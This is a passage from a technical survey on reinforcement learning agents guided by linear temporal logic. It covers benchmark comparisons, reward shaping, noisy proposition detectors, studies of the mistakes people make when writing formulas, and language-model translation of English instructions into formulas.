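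The 2026 tests used two harder environments. In the first, a robot drives between coloured zones, and once it enters a purple zone, all green zones vanish for the rest of the episode. In the second, the robot carries crates and vases around a warehouse. The comparison included GenZ-LTL, a 2025 method that gives the network only the current stage of the sequence. The table shows success rates averaged over the tasks in each group, with ten training runs per method.

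| Method | Zones, 5 ordinary tasks | Zones, 3 tasks that need foresight | Warehouse, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 33% | 41% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 85% | 77% |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 55% | 75% (simplified version) |
| StructLTL | 96% | 93% | 93% |

GenZ-LTL matches StructLTL as long as the stages don't interfere, and completes ordinary tasks in fewer steps. But it fails about half the time on tasks where completing the first stage carelessly can spoil a later one.

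Another experiment tested whether the structured conditions let the network combine what it had learned. Both networks were trained on conditions with at most two propositions joined by "and", then tested on conditions with three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes, depending on the task. DeepLTL succeeded in 70% to 78% of episodes on three of the six tasks and 4% to 12% on the other three.

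### How far the skill generalises

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *SpecRLBench*, using 19 variants of three environments: a grid of letters, coloured zones and a robot arm. They trained five methods, not including StructLTL, for 15 million steps each. The table shows success rates on formulas like those in training and on unseen formulas with new or longer structures.

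| Method | Letters: familiar | Letters: unseen | Zones: familiar | Zones: unseen | Arm: familiar | Arm: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | 58% | 4% | 37% | 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% | 66% | 85% | 63% | 90% | 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% | 79% | 92% | 69% | 96% | 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 84% | 71% | 98% | 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to representations that don't carry over to unseen formulas. For DeepLTL, length alone could explain it, since successful episodes took about twice as many steps on the unseen formulas as on the familiar ones. An agent that completes one familiar formula 83% of the time would complete two in a row about 69% of the time (0.83²), and DeepLTL scored 70%. The same calculation gives 71% for the zones and 96% for the arm, where DeepLTL scored 71% and 95%. Squaring LTL2Action's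 59% gives 35%, but it scored 1%, so it does fail to generalize to new formulas. In the zones and with the arm, RAD-embeddings, which encodes the whole automaton, also declines more than length would explain.

Agents can also fail at endless tasks by breaking a rule, and running for longer gives them more chances to do so. DeepLTL violated the safety part of the formula in 17% to 34% of episodes in the zones, depending on the type of task, and in up to 37% with the letters. GenZ-LTL, the only method in the comparison that treats safety as an explicit constraint during training, violated it in at most 5% of episodes.

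Success rates also fell when Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot with a four-legged one, replaced distance sensors with a camera, limited how far the agent could see, or let the zones move. With several robots at once, GenZ-LTL completed 69% to 80% of the tasks. The robots could not carry out some instructions, such as one requiring them all to arrive at exactly the same moment, because they had no way to coordinate their timing.

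GenZ-LTL comes from the group that built SpecRLBench, and StructLTL did best in its own developers' tests. These results could arise without either group being unfair. The SpecRLBench environments contain nothing like the purple zone that makes the green ones vanish, so GenZ-LTL loses little there by looking only at the current stage.

### When the first reward is far away

An agent that trains on random sequences can begin with short ones, but an agent that trains on a single long formula has no easier version to start from. Suppose the formula requires it to find a key and then a door. If the reward comes only when the automaton reaches an accepting state, the agent gets nothing for finding the key until it has also found the door, so early in training the reward doesn't distinguish useful experiences from useless ones.

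Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, address this problem by calculating how promising each automaton state is before the agent has reached the accepting state. The calculation requires the probability of each move between automaton states. They start with the optimistic assumption that all moves the automaton's edges allow from a state are equally likely, and revise it as the agent gathers experience. Probabilities estimated only from an untrained agent's moves would make every state's value zero, because such an agent never reaches the accepting state.

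Let K(b, b′) be the estimated probability of moving from automaton state b to b′. The value of a state is

$$V(b) = R(b) + \gamma(b) \sum_{b'} K(b,b')\,V(b')$$

where R(b) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others. The discount γ(b) is below 1 only in accepting states, so the agent loses nothing by taking its time between them. A move from b to b′ then earns the extra reward γ(b′)V(b′) − V(b), a form of potential-based shaping.

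For example, suppose the instruction about the key, the door and the nails has a discount of 0.75 in the accepting state. Under the optimistic guess, staying put, getting the key and stepping on a nail each have a probability of 1/3 from "no key yet". The probabilities from "key, no door yet" are the same, with the door in place of the key. From "done", staying and stepping on a nail each have a probability of 1/2. The resulting values are 0.4 for "no key yet", 0.8 for "key, no door yet", 1.6 for "done" and 0 after a nail.

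| Event | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| ordinary step | 0 |
| reaching the key | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 |
| reaching the door with the key | 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.8 = +0.4 |
| nail before the key | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
| nail after the key | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

The agent now gets feedback at every stage, and the penalty for stepping on a nail grows with the progress it would lose. The guess also changes with experience. In their grid tests, Bagatella and colleagues gave it the weight of 1,000 observations. If an agent steps on a nail in each of its first 1,000 episodes without ever reaching the key, the value of "no key yet" drops to about 0.16. The reward for reaching the key then rises to 0.64, and the penalty for another nail falls to 0.16.

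In grid worlds, the method helped most where undirected exploration failed, such as in a long corridor with everything outside it forbidden or a room where the agent had to visit several zones in order. Results were noisier with simulated robots (an arm, a four-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah"), but the method did about as well as the best alternatives on easier tasks and probably better on harder ones. Each agent learned to follow only one formula, so these tests don't show whether the extra reward would also help a network that has to follow many.

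### What the instruction leaves out

Suppose a user gives a trained agent the formula `eventually door` in the room with the key and the nails. The formula leaves out two things, and the agent can make up for only one of them.

The agent can handle a formula that doesn't mention the key. In training, sequences that ended at the door earned a reward only when the agent fetched the key first, which encouraged the network to learn that the door needs one. The zones with the vanishing green areas test this kind of knowledge. The formulas don't need to include the rule that purple removes green, yet StructLTL succeeded on 93% of the episodes where this rule mattered.

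The formula `eventually door` doesn't mention nails, so its reach-avoid sequence has `{door}` to reach and nothing to avoid. An R-MAX agent with equally incomplete advice would still lose nine extra points on each nail and learn to go round. This agent gets no penalty for stepping on a nail, but each extra step slightly reduces the value of the reward at the door. If the route across three nails is one step shorter, the agent should take it, and more training will only make it do so more reliably. Training with random lists of things to avoid even teaches the network that anything not on the list is allowed.

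Benchmarks can't detect this problem because they check the agent's trace against the same formula. An agent that crosses three nails on its way to the door counts as a success. The user can add `always not nail`, but must anticipate the nails and every other hazard in the room.

When a formula leaves out a step needed to satisfy it, the agent has to find that step anyway to succeed. But it has no reason to follow a preference that the formula leaves out unless something else, such as a separate reward or a shield, encourages or enforces it.

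### Formulas that cannot be satisfied

Some formulas ask for the impossible, and how easily a program can notice depends on why they are impossible.

The formula `eventually key and always not key` contradicts itself. The search through the automaton finds no path to an accepting loop, so a program could reject the formula before the agent moves. The formula `eventually (key1 and key2)` is logically consistent, but the agent can't satisfy it if the keys lie on different squares. StructLTL builds its conditions from a list of the labels that can occur in the environment. No label on the list contains both keys, so a program could also detect this problem in advance.

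A door behind a solid wall is harder to detect, because the automaton contains no map of the room. The only warning is the network's value estimate, which should be low. But the agent uses these estimates to compare sequences, and follows the best one however low its value. A user could set a minimum, though a low estimate may also mean that the task is possible and the network is bad at it. SpecRLBench's scoring has the same ambiguity, because an episode that runs out of time without success or violation counts as "others" whether the agent was slow or the task was impossible.

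RepairRL, which rewrites shields, can prove that a specification is impossible to guarantee, but only because it has a model of what the environment might do.

How an agent responds to an impossible formula depends on how it was rewarded in training. StructLTL rewards only a complete sequence, so an agent that recognised the formula was impossible would have no reason to fetch the key. It would do best to stay off the nails until time ran out. An agent trained with GenZ-LTL handles one stage at a time, so it would presumably fetch the key and then get stuck looking for the door.

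The extra reward of Bagatella and colleagues leads to partial satisfaction as a side effect. They prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof covers only policies that keep returning to accepting states, and no policy can do that when the door is walled off. Rewards are not discounted before the first accepting state, so the extra rewards add up to the value of the last automaton state minus that of the first. With the numbers above, an agent that gets the key and then stays off the nails ends with +0.4, one that does nothing ends with 0, and one that steps on a nail before finding the key ends with −0.4. Without the extra reward, all three would earn 0.

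Satisfying part of a formula isn't always better than satisfying none of it. If the instruction is to open a gate and then close it, and the gate jams, an agent that completes as many stages as it can will leave the gate open. The minimum-regret rule for uncertain formulas is a more deliberate way to give partial credit, because it weighs whole formulas against each other.

### When the detector is wrong

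All the success rates above come from tests in which the agent always knows which propositions are true. SpecRLBench gives the agent this information at every step, even when the robot's only sensor is a camera. Jackermeier and colleagues list as a limitation that StructLTL needs a correct labelling function, which determines the true propositions, and they suggest using pretrained models to detect them.

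A detector error can do lasting damage because the automaton's state depends on past detections. If the detector mistakes a bottle opener for the key, the automaton moves to "key, no door yet" and stays there, and the agent walks to a locked door. Missing the key does less harm, since the agent can step onto its square again. For `always not nail`, a false alarm does permanent damage. Reward machines often have a special state for this. In the definition used by *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a rejecting state represents unrecoverable failure, so one falsely detected nail could end the task.

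Even a detector that rarely errs is likely to make a mistake over many steps. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 steps is 63%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study this problem with a mining robot. The robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from iron pyrite. It has only a rough probability that each grid cell contains gold, and for one cell with pyrite that probability is 0.6.

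They compare three ways to track the reward machine's state. The *naive* method treats any probability of at least 0.5 as a "yes". When the robot digs in the pyrite cell, the machine moves to "has gold", and no later observation moves it back.

*Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead. If B_t(u) is the probability of state u at step t, and M_t(σ) is the detector's probability for label σ, then

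$$B_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma\,:\,\delta(u',\sigma)=u} B_{t-1}(u')\,M_t(\sigma)$$

This looks like the obvious improvement, but it goes wrong as soon as the robot digs in the same place again. After one dig, the probability of "has gold" is 0.6. After the second it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84:

| Digs in the pyrite cell | Naive | Independent updating | Belief the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
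| 1 | has gold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | has gold | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 3 | has gold | 0.936 | 0.6 |

The second dig provides no new evidence. If the cell contains gold, the first dig already produced some, and if it doesn't, more digging won't help. The figure of 0.84 would be right for two different cells with unrelated errors. But a detector's errors tend to repeat when it is used twice on the same cell, and the formula treats the two results as independent. An agent that needs to be 80% sure before driving to the depot could reach that threshold by digging twice in a worthless cell. Li and colleagues warn that such errors can have unintended or dangerous results.

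The third method, called TDM, uses a model to predict the state of the reward machine directly from the whole history. Because it doesn't multiply the detector's separate answers together, it can take into account that both digs were in one cell. When the agent can observe the full state of the environment, a perfect detector is possible in principle, and all three methods would work with one. Li and colleagues classify only TDM as consistent when the agent can observe just part of the state. In their experiments, which included image-like observations and partly hidden environments, using the structure of the task in this way improved learning speed and total reward.

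The policy receives the agent's observations as well as the predicted state, and it is trained on the true rewards. Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector therefore does not affect which policy is best, although it can make that policy easier or harder to learn. A mining robot that digs in the pyrite cell and gets no reward at the depot can learn to avoid that cell, even if its detector still reports a 60% chance of gold there.

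That correction depends on rewards that don't come from the faulty detector. DeepLTL and StructLTL calculate their rewards from the labels. If the same detector supplied the labels in training, a robot that dug up pyrite and took it to the depot would receive its full reward and would have no evidence that it had failed.

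## How people and language models get formulas wrong

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the bad formulas deliberately to see how an agent would cope. Outside the laboratory, a formula is often wrong because its author wrote something other than what they meant. An agent with its own rewards may recover from such a mistake, but a shield enforces the formula as written, and an agent whose whole task is the formula has no other guidance.

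### Three tasks with coloured lights

Greenman and colleagues began their 2022 study after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

The tests ran in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course answered questions and wrote new ones for each other, which showed where people tended to disagree. The later rounds reused the most revealing questions with 57 students, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants wrote formulas for English sentences, described formulas in English, and decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

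| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Describing a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Matching formulas to traces was easier still. Evidence of a misconception appeared in 64 of the 513 answers from the 57 students, but in only 4 of the 116 from experienced researchers.

The gap between writing formulas and describing them may be smaller than it looks. Someone who describes `red until green` as "red is on until green is on" gets the answer right whether or not they know that green has to come on eventually. The tasks also used different sentences and formulas, so some of the gap could come from the choice of questions. Still, an adviser has to write formulas, and more than a quarter of those the researchers wrote were wrong.

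The next table gives an example of each main mistake. The last column shows how often each mistake occurred among the 398 formulas that people wrote in the last three rounds.

| Mistake | Correct formula | What people wrote | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | `always (red implies always green)` | `always (red implies green)` | 64 |
| Other unstated conditions | `red until always not red` | `red and eventually always not red` | 42 |
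| Wrong or extra temporal operator | `red until green` | `(always red) until green` | 25 |
| Wrong connective or proposition | `always red` | `always green` | 17 |
| Right condition, wrong moment | `red until (green and eventually blue)` | `(red until green) and eventually blue` | 17 |
| Missing "eventually" | `eventually red` | `red` | 13 |
| "Until" without an end | `red until green` | `(red until green) and eventually green` | 2 |
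| "Until" as a switch | `red until ((not red) and green)` | `red until green` | 0 |

The two misunderstandings of "until" at the bottom of the table were rare when people wrote formulas but common when they read them. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, thought `red until green` could be true even if green never came on. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on. The formula in the third column for "until" without an end is correct, but its unnecessary `eventually green` suggests that the person who wrote it didn't know "until" already requires green to come on. Greenman and colleagues warn that correct answers can hide misconceptions in this way.

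A missing "always" is easy to overlook because people rarely say it in English. Someone who wants the agent to avoid nails might write `not nail`, which only requires that the agent doesn't start on a nail. A shield built from this formula would block nothing after that. If the formula were only advice about where to explore, the agent would lose a useful warning and step on a few more nails.

People also make mistakes when they read operators as ordinary English words. Some participants wrote `red and green` for "red and then green", but the formula means that both hold at the same moment. The students used Alloy, whose version of LTL writes "next" as `after`. Some put `after` between two conditions, as in English ("red after not red"). Alloy treated the space before `after` as an "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The board that maintains Alloy agreed to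 change this rule after hearing about the results.

Even researchers who study these mistakes make them. Greenman and colleagues incorrectly describe `(always red) until (not red)`, a common wrong answer, as unsatisfiable. If the red light is off at the start, "until" is satisfied immediately and requires nothing of its left side, so the formula means `not red`. Their catalogue also lists `eventually red` as a mistaken version of `(not red) until red`, but the two are equivalent. If red ever comes on, there is a first time, and it was off until then.

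### On exactly once

One question asked for a formula that says the red light is on in exactly one state. A popular wrong answer was

`eventually (red and next always not red)`

The trace `{red}`, `{}`, `{red}`, `{}` satisfies this formula, although red is on twice, because "eventually" can refer to the second red state instead of the first. People who wrote the formula seem to have assumed that "eventually" always refers to the first. Twelve of the 57 students and two formal methods researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. The formula for "the key, then the door" has a similar gap, since it doesn't restrict visits to the door before the key.

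The usual correction is `(not red) until (red and next always not red)`, which rules out an earlier red state. It works on infinite traces but fails on finite ones when the light comes on only in the last state of an episode. There is no next state, so the part with "next" is false and the formula rejects a trace that it should accept. Replacing `next always not red` with `not next eventually red` solves the problem, because the new part is true at the last state.

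In 2024, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues examined this kind of difference in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They collected over 3,000 answers from two classes that had studied finite traces, from people connected with a research symposium on the subject, and from beginners on an embedded systems course. The beginners took one test after only reading a textbook and a harder one after a lecture.

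| Wrong answers | Class of 2023 | Class of 2024 | Symposium | Beginners, before lecture | Beginners, after lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| Describing a formula | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Matching a trace | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the groups answered different sets of questions. Greenman and colleagues also gave the symposium group a 15-minute slot for the test, although more than half of them finished later. But in every group, writing was the hardest of these tasks and matching the easiest.

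Some errors were specific to finite traces. One formula says that whenever red is on, it goes off in the next state and on again in the one after:

`always (red implies next ((not red) and next red))`

One participant wrongly said that the trace would need at least three states. No finite trace with a red state satisfies the formula, since each red state requires another one two steps later. An agent with finite episodes and this formula as its task could succeed only by never turning the light on.

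Beginners also tended to think that "next" covers a stretch of time. When asked for a formula meaning that red can't stay on for three states in a row, they gave `always not next next next red` eleven times. This formula requires red to be off three steps after every state, so red can never be on after the third state.

Greenman and colleagues suggest that software could catch several of these mistakes as people type a formula. It could report how long a trace must be to satisfy the formula, show traces that satisfy it in unexpected ways, or warn about an "always" inside an "until", which people rarely intend.

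### Does this formula guarantee a win?

A person who checks a formula before giving it to an agent needs to know more than whether one trace satisfies it. They need to know whether *every* trace that satisfies it is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this skill with 62 adults, most of them volunteers from a university's general research pool and some from formal methods groups. (Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.)

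The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can compare numbers and set time limits, such as "between steps 10 and 20, stay more than 2 squares away". Participants saw a grid with a game of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Next to the grid was a specification for blue's plans, and the participant chose one of three answers:

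- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Participants earned $5 plus about 67 cents per correct answer, and the best performer got another $25.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

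Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were right more often than not about valid specifications, and wrong more often than not about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for a single winning plan and stop when they find it. A reader can make the same mistake with the formula `eventually door` in the room with nails, by imagining the sensible route, seeing that it satisfies the formula, and not thinking of the route across three nails, which also satisfies it.

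Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the trace-matching answers from the 2022 study. People were better at recognising when a trace satisfied a formula than when it violated one.

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to accuracy. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

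Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy didn't vary significantly with the format, the length of the formula or how deeply its parts were nested. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem, since replacing every symbol with a word didn't noticeably help. The study could have missed a modest benefit from presentation, however, because it had only 62 participants and their scores varied widely.

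The researchers also searched papers from 2012 to 2022 for evidence behind the common claim that temporal logic makes a system's behaviour interpretable to people. They found 25 papers that made such a claim, but no paper had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

The experiment is limited as evidence about LTL advice because it used STL and tested reading formulas, not writing them. Its "experts" were only 13 people, who may never have had to check formulas by hand. The participants were new to the game, and a mistake cost them less than a dollar. An engineer who knows a machine well and could be blamed for an accident might take more care.

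Even so, the results matter for proposals to have a person approve a formula before an agent uses it. For example, when RepairRL weakens a guarantee, an engineer could review the new version first. If reviewers tend to accept whatever they are shown, they are likely to miss bad repairs, particularly those that permit something dangerous in a rare situation. Learned formulas are even harder to review. The rule for moving down in RockSample looked like advice about movement, and it takes some work to see that it only banned distant checks.

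### Training and better feedback

Siu and colleagues recommended asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. They also recommended pairing each specification with examples of the behaviour it allows, and suggested training people to look for ways to break rules, as auditors do.

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work on a problem instead of only reading about it. The paper's title, "STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)", suggests that validation remained difficult.

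For LTL, there is now a free online tutor based on the catalogue of mistakes, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe. It generates a random formula, turns it into an English sentence, and then makes wrong answers by applying one known mistake at a time. Take "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later":

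| Answer offered | Mistake behind it |
|---|---|
| `always (engine implies eventually headlight)` | none |
| `engine implies eventually headlight` | missing "always" |
| `always (engine implies headlight)` | missing "eventually" |
| `eventually (engine implies headlight)` | wrong temporal operator |

Each wrong answer corresponds to a particular mistake, so the tutor can estimate what a learner misunderstands and choose later questions to match. After an error, it shows the learner a trace on which the chosen formula and the correct one differ. After five errors, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception.

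By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. A missing "always" was again the most common mistake, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. This error rate is lower than in the earlier studies, where people wrote formulas, but picking a formula from a list is easier. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether people who use the tutor get better at LTL.

### One sentence, three formulas

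Some wrong answers in the 2022 study came from ambiguous questions. One question contained the phrase "blue will turn on", which was meant to say that blue is on now or later, but some people reasonably took it to mean that blue is off now and comes on later. Eighteen of the students' formulas were correct for an unintended reading of the question. After the questions were reworded, this was true of only one of the formulas written by researchers.

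The two readings give the formulas `eventually blue` and `(not blue) and eventually blue`. A third possible reading, that blue changes from off to on at some point whether or not it is on now, gives `eventually ((not blue) and next blue)`.

| Trace | `eventually blue` | `(not blue) and eventually blue` | `eventually ((not blue) and next blue)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{}`, `{blue}` | true | true | true |
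| `{blue}`, `{blue}` | true | false | false |
| `{blue}`, `{}`, `{blue}` | true | false | true |

All three formulas give the same result when the light starts off, so a user who tests them only in that case will see no difference. If the light is already on, a robot given the first formula has completed its task before it moves. A robot given the second has already failed and cannot recover, and one given the third has to switch the light off and on again.

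Knowing LTL better would not have prevented this, because each formula correctly translates one possible meaning of the sentence. Only the speaker can say which meaning they wanted, and they may not have thought about it.

### Translation by language models

People have long tried to spare users from writing formulas. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) mentions a system that accepts robot goals in a restricted form of English and another with a graphical interface. Large language models have made it practical to accept ordinary English instead.

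The simplest translator is a language model prompted with an explanation of LTL, a few examples and a request for a formula. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, object that such translators treat the model's answer as correct and don't indicate how likely it is to be wrong. Language models can be confidently wrong. In the study by Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, for instance, a model's advice to a simulated car required a trip through an intersection that the task didn't need.

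ConformalNL2LTL builds the formula in small steps. At each step, the prompt contains the instruction, the robot's skills and the formula so far, and the model proposes one more operator or proposition. The program asks several times and uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. It then works as follows:

1. It keeps every answer whose confidence is high enough. If only one remains, it adds that answer to the formula.
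2. If several remain, it puts the same question to another language model and keeps the answers that both models support.
3. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. If there is none, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

Suppose the program asks one model ten times how to continue a formula, and the model answers `until` six times, `eventually` three times and `always` once. With a threshold of 25%, the program keeps `until` and `eventually`. If it keeps `until` and `always` from the other model's answers, only `until` is on both lists, so the program doesn't ask the user.

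The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses examples with known correct answers. Roughly, it sets the threshold low enough to keep the correct answer in the required share of those examples. The required share must apply to whole formulas, because one wrong step can make the whole formula wrong. If a formula takes ten steps and errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step makes only about 90% of formulas correct. For 99% of formulas to be correct, about 99.9% of steps must be correct.

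In the experiments, the method reached success rates such as 99% on new instructions and asked the user for help at a rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, the additional language model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The 0.378% and 4% figures are consistent if the first is a rate per step and a formula takes about ten steps. Even without any help, the method did better than the earlier translators it was compared with.

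A 99% success rate may not be enough for someone who gives many instructions. Over 50 independent instructions, the chance of at least one wrong formula is about 39%. The 99% is also an average, so a translator could meet that target even if it got every instruction containing the word "unless" wrong, provided those were only one in a hundred.

The guarantee holds only for instructions that resemble the examples used to set the threshold. A company that calibrated the translator on warehouse commands couldn't rely on the guarantee in a hospital. Sundarsingh and colleagues report strong experimental results on instructions that didn't resemble the calibration examples, but the guarantee doesn't cover those instructions.

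The method also relies on the user to choose correctly among the remaining answers. This is reasonable when the choice is between a red box and a blue one, but the experiments with people suggest that many users would choose wrongly between `until` and another temporal operator.

### When the reference formula is wrong

To score a translator, researchers need a reference formula for each test sentence, which they treat as correct. A program can then check whether the translator's formula means the same as the reference, even if the two look different. For example, `not eventually nail` counts as correct when the reference is `always not nail`. But the program can't check whether the reference captures the meaning of the sentence.

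Sundarsingh and colleagues count a translation as correct if every plan that satisfies the formula also carries out the instruction, and vice versa. Their own example shows how demanding this is. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", they give the formula

`eventually (pick_up_red_box and eventually (storage and put_down))`

where `put_down` is true when the robot puts down whatever it is carrying. Suppose the robot picks up the red box, puts it down again in the corridor, then takes a blue box to storage and puts that down. The formula is true, and the red box is still in the corridor.

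A robot with only this instruction has no reason to pick up a blue box. But if the user wants both boxes in storage, the translator might join two formulas of this form with "and". A robot that can carry one box at a time could then lift the red box, put it straight back, and take only the blue one to storage. This satisfies both formulas with a single trip, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would prefer it. The error resembles one that Greenman and colleagues found in people's formulas, where two conditions were meant to describe the same event but different events could satisfy them.

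Ambiguous sentences also make translators hard to evaluate. If the reference for "blue will turn on" is `eventually blue`, a translator that chooses another reasonable reading scores zero on that sentence. If the test set contains only clear sentences, a high score is weak evidence of how the translator handles unclear ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues' example prompt is for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models presumably make fewer mistakes. But they can't tell from an ambiguous sentence alone which reading the speaker intended, although they could ask.

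Another way to prevent slips is to limit what the translator can write. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) draws on a library of patterns that recur in robot missions. Each pattern is a formula with gaps for propositions, such as `eventually …` for a visit, `always not …` for something to avoid, and `always eventually …` for a patrol. A translator that fills in the avoidance pattern can't leave out the "always". It can still choose the wrong pattern, or use one where it doesn't fit, such as the patrol pattern in a finite episode.

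*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates an instruction into LTL and works out which objects the words refer to. Its planner then constructs a plan that satisfies the formula. The plan is guaranteed to be right only if the formula, the identification of the objects and the model of the robot's actions are right. Someone still has to inspect the translation to check whether the formula expresses what the user wanted, which is close to the task that Siu and colleagues' participants found so hard.

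### Judging behaviour instead of formulas

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from the observation that people who can't write temporal logic may still be able to judge whether a robot did the right thing and explain in ordinary words what bothered them. Its method learns formulas from these judgments and comments. Standard methods for learning a formula from a teacher also ask whether a proposed formula is exactly right, and a teacher needs training in logic to answer that.

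This suits the mistakes that people make with "until". Suppose a user says "stay away from the door until you have the key", and a translator can't decide between these formulas:

- `(not door) until key`
- `((not door) until key) or always not door`

Only the second allows an episode in which the robot visits neither the key nor the door. The user may well not know the difference, but the program can show them such an episode and ask whether it is acceptable. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah's table-setting robot chose its questions in a similar way.

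Users who judge a single episode also don't have to imagine every plan that a specification allows, which was the hardest part of Siu and colleagues' task. They may still tend to approve, since a user who watches a robot do something harmless but pointless may say "fine" without much thought.

The questions can only distinguish between formulas already on the program's list. Both of the formulas above allow the robot to walk over nails. If every candidate does, none of the questions will be about nails, and the user will have a chance to object only if the robot happens to step on one in an episode the user sees.
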